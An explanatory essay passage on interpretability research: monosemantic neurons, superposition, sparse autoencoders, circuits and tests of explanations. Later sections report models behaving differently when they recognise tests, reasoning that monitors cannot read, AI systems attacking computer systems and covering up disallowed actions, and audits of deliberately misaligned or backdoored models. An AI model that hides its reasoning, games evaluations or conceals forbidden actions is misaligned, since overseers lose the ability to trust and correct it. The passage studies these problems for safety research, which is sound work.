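The two GPT-2 figures describe the same network, and the 70% has a sampling error of only about four percentage points either way. But the figures measure different things. In 2023 a neuron passed if a simulator could predict its activations from GPT-4's description. In 2026 it passed if its responses seemed to have one main meaning. A neuron with one meaning would fail the 2023 test if GPT-4 described it badly, and a neuron with a single vague theme could pass the 2026 test even if nobody could predict its activations. The newer work also had better AI tools, and the published figures don't show how much of the rise comes from the tools and how much from the change of definition. Researchers could find out by running the 2023 test on new descriptions of the same 500 neurons.

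The result also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations makes a neuron's role look broader. But some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool did not detect because it used only the text before each word. When he examined smaller sets more closely and counted only strong activations, Cammarata put the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

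Cammarata says that he added a number only because early readers wanted one, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable when studying one neuron at a time, but the essay's broader claim is about most neurons, so it needs a count that other people can repeat.

### Objections and the technical paper

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also told the Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it.

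The essay promised a technical paper, and some sceptics said they would wait for it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored, appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper partly answers Nanda's objection because it replaces "one main job" with something the researchers could measure.

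Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers on each run raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its few strongest activations, so describing only those covers most of what it does. However, the 2.9% is an average, and the loss may have risen much more on a few kinds of text.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron's activation in different contexts and which later ones used its output, then grouped contexts with similar traces into modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Defining modes this way is better than grouping texts by theme, because the network can treat two texts alike even when they look unrelated. The paper also makes a more cautious claim than the essay, saying that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.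 Its appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. If a neuron is rarely active, a judge this accurate can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks. Suppose that a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000 and that the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of either kind. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick 4,995 of the others. Random text also contains few passages that resemble the ones a neuron responds to but don't activate it. "US states" would score well as a description of a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because hardly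 any random passage mentions another state.

The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, measured the damage to the model, and then replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description. The predictions repaired 73% of the damage that perfect predictions would have repaired. If switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and perfect predictions could undo 8 of them, the description would undo about 5.8. The test is similar to OpenAI's ablation score, and its result is the best evidence in the paper that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

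Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection. Such a text shows that the description names one thing that activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out others. MAIA mistakenly took its underwater picture to rule them out.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the choice of test texts, pointing out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. The objection matters because averages over ordinary text give rare situations almost no weight. A neuron could behave as described in 99.99% of cases and do something else in the cases a safety researcher cares about. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold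 for models whose architecture is secret.

### Independent evidence from what neurons add

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, have since reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. An active neuron in a language model always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information passing through the network, so only the size and sign of its contribution can change. They used the Jacobian lens to translate these contributions into words.

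One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated situations, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, even though its output has one meaning. An automated description based on its inputs didn't mention John. In the cases researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

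This figure measures what a neuron adds in a particular case, not how easily someone could list the situations in which the neuron is active, so it doesn't confirm the 90%. Someone who knew only that a neuron writes "John" would have trouble predicting that it responds to a question about password security.

Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The need to change many neurons may be why Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

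### Superposition after the essay

The strongest evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was the car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. If the network was storing "car" there, a later neuron should recover it from the right combination of dog neurons. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that nothing reads that combination. It was their only example, and he knows of no other published one.

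His other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, whose last layer he says is hard to interpret because of faults in the network's architecture. When he made ordinary improvements, without adding neurons or changing the training data, nearly every neuron in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general, while those in the larger ones distinguished particular kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that smaller networks will pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

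This tests superposition directly and is more convincing than the new interpretation of one famous neuron. However, it depends on what counts as "easily interpretable", since a coarse category and an arbitrary mixture can be hard to tell apart. It doesn't contradict the results from the tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues, because the artificial features in those networks were active independently of each other and couldn't be grouped into a broader category. A real network can often save space by representing two similar cars in the same way.

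Other evidence still points to features that no single neuron represents. Gorton's sparse autoencoder found curve detectors in the early layers of InceptionV1 at orientations missing from the neurons. The faults that Cammarata describes affected the later layers, so they don't obviously explain this result. But a feature can be spread over several neurons without overlapping any other feature, as in the two-neuron example of dogs and cars.

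*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives two further ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. A network may represent a feature as something other than a direction, so that, for example, a medium activation could stand for one thing and a high activation for another. It may also build its response from parts, without a separate feature for each combination. A V-shape neuron that helps to recognise both cats and cars would be close to this second case, so the new reading of the neuron fits something that critics of the simple story had already described.

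Even if every neuron had exactly one job, superposition could remain elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL passes information between its layers as a list of 1,600 numbers, and all 307,200 neurons add to the numbers in this list. The list has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, so if the neurons contribute more distinct features than that, some features must overlap. Cammarata's results concern the neurons, so a method that can separate features in the list is still needed.

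### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Autoencoders were supposed to solve that problem, but their reconstructions are incomplete. Researchers usually report the part of the variance that is missing:

$$\text{missing share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

The share of variance that an autoencoder misses is the average squared error of its reconstruction divided by the variance of the activations. This share was up to 35% for the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

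Common features count for much more in this calculation than rare ones, so the result does not mean that 35% of the features were missing. A feature that is active on one token in 100, always with a strength of 1, contributes about 0.01 to the variance. A feature of the same strength that is active on one token in a million contributes 10,000 times less. An autoencoder could miss thousands of such features and still have an excellent reconstruction score. Because it can learn only a limited number of features, training will favour the common ones.

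*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about Cammarata's claim, quotes a more pessimistic suggestion from Olah, who now leads interpretability research at Anthropic. He says that a large fraction of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Some features could be unobservable because they are rare. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, a billion training tokens will contain about one example of it, which is too few for an autoencoder to learn from.

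Some of the error may come from the shape of the features rather than their number. Goodfire argues that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes, while sparse autoencoders can find only straight lines. Suppose a network represents hue as a position on a circle, and an autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With four evenly spaced features, it loses about 18% of the variance on average. With twelve, it loses about 2%, but the description is worse because a single property now appears as twelve separate features, each with its own label.

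Working with the neurons themselves avoids reconstruction error, since a list of all the neurons leaves nothing out. But part of the network still goes unexplained. In the experiments of Tigges and colleagues, this part includes the weak activations they removed and the 27% of repairable damage that the descriptions failed to repair. A list of neurons also doesn't show which features the network spreads across several of them.

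### Is "pointed things" a name?

People can usually find something in common among any collection of objects. Cats and cars both have V shapes, but they also have two bright round things at the front, eyes or headlights. A label that somebody chose after looking at the images a neuron responds to may only summarise those images. The label is a useful name if someone who hasn't seen them can use it to predict how the neuron responds to new ones.

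For the cat and car neuron, the new images should include ones for which the two descriptions disagree:

| New image | Prediction from "V shapes" | Prediction from "cats and cars" |
|---|---|---|
| Slice of pizza with its point down | Active | Inactive |
| Long-haired cat with a round face | Inactive | Active |
| Cat with a narrow, pointed face | Active | Active |
| Orange | Inactive | Inactive |

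Only the first two rows can distinguish between the descriptions. The responses to pool tables and flames are evidence of the first kind and support the V shape. If the round-faced cat also activates the neuron, neither description is complete. That seems quite possible, since feature visualisation for this neuron produced whiskers, eyes and shiny car fronts, none of which are necessary for a plain V shape. The description also has to predict the response to cat legs.

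The label is still vague, as the dobermann shows. A dobermann has a narrow muzzle and often pointed ears, so someone who knew only the label "pointed things" might well expect the neuron to respond to one, but the neuron doesn't. "V shape" is somewhat more exact, but people would still have to agree on how wide the V can be and which way it points. Researchers could measure how vague a label is by having several people sort new images using only the written description, then checking how well they agree with each other and how well their sorting predicts the activations.

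Another control would measure how easily people and language models find common themes. Researchers could mix the top images of two randomly chosen neurons and ask for a single description, without revealing that they were mixed. If people or models found a convincing theme in half of these mixtures, finding one for most real neurons would be much weaker evidence that each neuron has a single function. Heap and colleagues applied the same logic when they scored descriptions of networks with random weights.

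Recursive generalisation makes the problem harder because a long enough chain of small steps can make almost any two things "related". The chain was real for the "iy" neuron, but nobody could have predicted "do it yourself" from "iy" alone. An accurate description of such a neuron has to list its branches, and a researcher can list only those somebody has found.

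## Can descriptions of parts explain every behaviour?

Suppose researchers solve these problems and find an accurate description of every neuron in a network. They might still be unable to explain why the network gave a particular answer. The hope of explaining everything a network does rests on four premises:

1. Researchers can describe every part of the network.
2. They can combine the descriptions into an account of each behaviour.
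3. The account is short enough for a person to use, or an AI system that people can trust is able to check it.
4. Researchers can tell whether the account leaves out anything important.

Cammarata claims less than this. In passages quoted in *I Can See Everything*, he argues that networks learn in one way rather than two, that studying their neurons directly now goes better than most people expect, and that each neuron researchers understand makes the next one easier. He concludes that neurons should at least be part of the toolkit, but calls the further idea that they might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative". That further idea depends on all four premises, and the last three could be false even if the first is true.

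### From neurons to circuits

Imagine a chatbot that guards a password. Neuron A has an activation of 1 when a user asks for the password, and neuron B has an activation of 1 when the user is authorised to have it. Otherwise they are 0. The chatbot reveals the password if a score is above zero. Here are two ways it could calculate the score:

$$\text{score}_1 = A + B - 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{score}_2 = A - B - 0.5$$

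With the first formula, the chatbot reveals the password only to authorised users who ask for it. With the second, it reveals the password only to unauthorised users who ask. The neurons and their descriptions are the same in both cases, and only the weights differ.

To explain a behaviour, researchers therefore have to trace neurons into circuits, and there are far more connections than neurons. With two layers of 10,000 neurons each, there are 20,000 neurons to describe but 100 million possible connections between the layers. This may be why estimates of how much researchers understand differ widely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people can so far explain under 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. The article also reports that Chris Potts of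 Stanford University sees Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

Combinations of neurons can also have effects that the neurons' individual descriptions don't suggest. In the Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda gives the far-fetched example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, too many to test separately. The weights narrow the search, since the neurons in many pairs probably have little effect on each other.

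Researchers have made some progress on tracing circuits. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identified already reflect each neuron's connections to others. Shone and Dunlap tested sending a neuron's output to different layers and found that it keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. If the direction for "John" changed in every layer, researchers would need a new dictionary for each layer of a circuit they traced.

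### How gaps add up

If researchers have correctly described 90% of a network's neurons and a behaviour depends on 20 neurons, the chance that they have described all 20 correctly is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This assumes that each neuron has the same, independent chance of being described correctly. The table shows how the result changes with the share of neurons described correctly and the number of neurons the behaviour depends on.

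| Share of neurons correctly described | Circuit of 5 neurons | Circuit of 20 neurons | Circuit of 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 97% | 86% | 54% | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

Gaps in the descriptions are unlikely to be independent. If the undescribed neurons belong mostly to the same few circuits, researchers will have complete descriptions of many more behaviours than the table suggests, and very poor descriptions of the rest. But the neurons that are hardest to describe may also do the most unusual things, which a safety researcher would particularly want to understand.

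How the neurons work together also matters. If 20 neurons each add an equal amount to the score for an answer, 18 good descriptions still account for nine-tenths of the score. If each neuron depends on the one before it, a single wrong description can make the whole explanation wrong, as a mistake about neuron B would for the password chatbot. Shone and Dunlap found that language models recall facts through several paths, so an explanation of how a model recalls a fact may still hold despite a few gaps.

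Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which every answer restricts the ones that cross it. If researchers know which neurons drive an unexplained neuron and which ones use its output, few descriptions will fit. The share of neurons they can describe should then rise as they work. This is a good reply to the calculation if the neighbouring descriptions are right. Wrong descriptions can also fit together, as happened when Claude labelled the outputs of Ahmed's renumbered classifier from the standard list of classes.

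### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that a network's whole computation consists of features represented this way, and that people can understand each feature on its own. If the hypothesis is true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and safety researchers could search it for dangerous features. Finding millions of understandable features doesn't establish the hypothesis, because the network may also do things that no catalogue of features would cover.

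Some parts of a computation have no meaning outside it. A program that repeats a procedure five times needs a counter to track how many times the procedure has run. The counter is simple, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network contained something similar, looking at the texts that activate it most might reveal nothing. Researchers would have to understand the procedure before they could understand the part.

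A catalogue can also become less useful as it grows. Suppose a network represents an object's colour, shape and size separately, with ten possible values for each. Thirty features are enough to describe every object. An autoencoder with room for more might learn a separate feature for each of the 1,000 combinations, such as "small red triangle". Its reconstructions could be excellent, but the longer list would hide that the network treats colour, shape and size separately. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have one feature for every example in its training data, which would explain nothing.

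The most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it followed a rule without representing the rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. A bacterium behaves in ways that help it reproduce, but nothing inside it represents reproduction as a goal. If a language model pursued a goal in this way, through many separate habits that happen to serve the goal, researchers looking for a feature that represents the goal would not find one.

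Researchers could describe every feature AlphaZero uses to evaluate a position and still not find the reason for a move in any of them, because AlphaZero chooses moves by comparing many possible continuations. People can still explain how it chooses, since they wrote the search procedure and it is short. Nobody wrote the procedure a language model uses, so researchers would have to discover it as well as the features.

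Catalogues are still useful. To prove that a model represents something worrying, researchers need to find only one feature and show that it affects the output. The strong hypothesis matters when they want to conclude from a catalogue that there is nothing to worry about.

### Behaviours made of many weak cues

Even a correct account of a behaviour may be too long to use. Suppose a classifier's score is a sum of *n* independent cues, each of which varies by the same amount from image to image, and cue *i* has strength *c*ᵢ. If researchers describe only the *k* strongest cues, the share of the variation in the score that they can explain is

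$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i^2}$$

If a network uses 1,000 equally strong cues, describing ten of them explains 1% of the variation. But if the second cue is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on, describing the ten strongest explains 94%. How well a short description works therefore depends on how quickly the cues weaken, which researchers can measure by removing cues one after another. The skin classifiers had one strong cue, hair, but it left much of the variation unexplained.

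Many equally important cues can still have a short description if they share a cause. For example, a thousand measurements of blood vessels at different points in the retina may together show only that the vessels are slightly wider. A thousand unrelated cues are harder to explain, because only a full list could describe them.

One reply is that people don't have to understand a system through its smallest parts. The computer scientist Peter Norvig makes this case in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, his answer to Noam Chomsky's criticism of statistical language models. He agrees that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by inspecting each one, but argues that people can learn a lot from where the model succeeds and fails, and from how its performance changes with the amount of data. *The Beauty of Something Grown* makes a similar point about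 steam engines, which people used long before thermodynamics explained them. Thermodynamics relates a gas's pressure to its temperature and volume without following any of its molecules.

Summaries work for questions about typical behaviour. An engineer, for example, needs to know the pressure in a boiler, not the position of each molecule. But whether a model will ever do a particular dangerous thing may depend on details that a summary averages out.

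Another reply is that nobody has to read the whole account at once. If a classifier can use 1,000 cues, perhaps only 15 are present in a given X-ray, and a doctor checking one diagnosis may need to review only those. But a regulator couldn't use that review to predict how the classifier will treat the next patient, whose X-ray may contain different cues.

### Explanations that only an AI can follow

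An AI system might be able to use an account of a network that is too long for people. Whether such an account counts as an explanation depends on what people need it for. If the aim is to predict the network's behaviour and repair its faults, an AI system that can reliably do both has a working explanation, even if it can't convey it to anyone. Researchers could check Claude's and Astra's Breakout programs against the network's moves without reading the programs. But someone judging whether a bank's model refused a loan for a fair reason needs an explanation that people can evaluate.

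Mathematicians face a similar problem with computer-checked proofs that are too long to read. They can still rely on such a proof because a comparatively small program, which people can inspect, checks every step. Some claims about networks are precise enough for this kind of check, such as the claim that no permitted input makes a certain output exceed 10. The claim that a neuron represents deception cannot be checked this way, because deception has no formal definition.

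For claims like these, people would have to rely on the judgement of another AI system, which they might understand no better than the first. Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they learned from the same data and miss the same errors. This risk arose in the medical studies, where MedGemma both named the features and judged the names.

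It seems reasonable to accept an explanation that only an AI can follow if it leads to many predictions that people can test. The tests then justify people's trust in the explanation, but only to the extent that they cover the situations that matter.

### Why a missing feature leaves no trace

When a description of a known neuron fails, researchers at least know that the neuron exists and that they don't understand it. But they don't know about features that no method has found, so they can't tell from a list of 10,000 correctly described features whether the network has 10,000 or a million.

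Researchers could estimate the total number of features by comparing lists made by two different methods. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. If each method finds 1,000 features and 500 are on both lists, the second method found half of the features on the first list. If it found about half of all features, the total is about 2,000, and about 500 are on neither list. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to miss the same rare features, which are hard for any method to find.

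### Removing parts

A more direct test is to remove everything the account doesn't cover and measure how much worse the network performs. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers replace the network's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then run the rest of the network.

In 2024 the results of this test were poor. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, estimated the effect of inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into one layer of a language model. The model usually became as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing circuits between features requires autoencoders in several layers at once, which could make its predictions even worse.

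Bushnaq argues that the usual way of reporting results hid how bad they were. Researchers reported how much an autoencoder raised the model's loss, but the same rise matters more when the loss is already low. A model's loss falls from 5.0 to 4.5 fairly quickly early in training, but a later fall from 2.0 to 1.5 takes far more computing power, so an autoencoder that raises the loss from 1.5 back to 2.0 undoes much more of what the model learned. An autoencoder might capture only half of the features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Nanda replied that the comparison seemed right to him but that the correct curve for converting loss into computing power is hard to find.

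The same caution applies to the 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues measured after switching off weak activations. Suppose doubling the computing power used in training lowers a model's loss by 3%. A 2.9% rise would then be about as bad as halving that computing power. The actual conversion depends on the model, but a small percentage rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean a small drop in ability.

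Like reconstruction scores, removal tests barely register rare features. Even a result that shows a large gap doesn't show what is in it.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should also let people predict what a network will do with inputs that nobody used to develop the explanation. If all the predictions are correct for *n* randomly chosen inputs, there is a simple upper limit on the true rate of failure *p*, with 95% confidence:

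$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 correct predictions, researchers can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10,000. That is a strong result for most scientific purposes, but a model that answers a billion questions could still behave unexpectedly 300,000 times.

The limit also applies only to the kinds of inputs the researchers sampled. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on tests and observations in more limited settings. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do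 better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured differed from those in real use.

Choosing inputs at random is an inefficient way to find rare failures. OpenAI also uses AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. The agents are more likely to find a failure, but their inputs aren't a random sample, so if they find nothing, researchers can't use the formula to calculate a failure rate.

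### Planting known faults

Researchers can measure how many faults a method misses by planting the faults themselves. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team or an AI agent has to find it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows what the fault is, it can count misses that nobody would notice in an ordinary audit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders on an auditing task, using a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents given the autoencoders' descriptions did better than agents using the comparison methods, and sometimes succeeded even without access to the data that had made the model misaligned. These results are evidence for the descriptions that the reconstruction score can't provide.

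Such tests usually involve few faults, so the results are uncertain. If investigators found 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would be about 68% to 99%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Someone has to think of a fault before planting it, so it will usually have a name, and recent training on a narrow set of examples may leave unusually clear traces. Investigators also need to specify what counts as finding a fault, because in the audits of poisoned models' weights, Astra could often identify the poisoned model without finding its trigger keyword.

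Together, the three kinds of test can put limits on what an account leaves out in situations researchers have sampled or imagined, but they can't show that nothing important is missing. That would require a proof about every possible input, and nobody has defined "important" precisely enough for such a proof.

### Full explanation or narrower tools

Some researchers doubt that a full explanation is possible even in principle. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo funciona*, an article on a Spanish technology site, quotes a talk that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave in October 2024. Bengio said that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't expect people ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks, although they might find some interesting clues. He hopes instead to build AI systems that reach their answers through steps people can interpret.

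Under Bengio's approach, a system would first list its assumptions and then draw conclusions from them, so people could check both without understanding the network that produced them. They would still have to verify that the system reaches its answers this way, because it could list plausible assumptions and decide on other grounds. Bengio gave the talk two years before Cammarata's essay, but better descriptions of neurons would not by themselves resolve a doubt about how the parts combine.

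Other researchers have changed their priorities without claiming that a full explanation is impossible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that their team at Google DeepMind shifted its focus over the course of a year from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to specific safety problems. The team chooses problems on which interpretability researchers have an advantage and judges progress by measurable results.

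Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of abstraction, which is closer to Norvig's advice.

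Lindsey's main reason is urgency. Companies monitor their models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that weren't allowed. To find out why, investigators need to know what a model was representing when it acted. They can't wait for a complete account of the network, which they may not need anyway.

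Cammarata shares this goal but disagrees about how best to reach it. He argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most, because each neuron that researchers explain makes its neighbours easier to explain. On this view, "deception" is a useful starting point, but several mechanisms probably contribute to deceptive behaviour, and a monitor that looks for a single concept could miss some of them. Researchers could compare the two approaches by training models to deceive in several ways, then checking whether a monitor for deception or a detailed map of the neurons detects more of these kinds of deception.

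The change at Anthropic began well before Cammarata published his essay, so it can't have been a judgement of his results. Shone and Dunlap also published their study of neurons on Anthropic's research blog ten days before Lindsey's announcement. The change therefore doesn't show that the company has given up on describing neurons.
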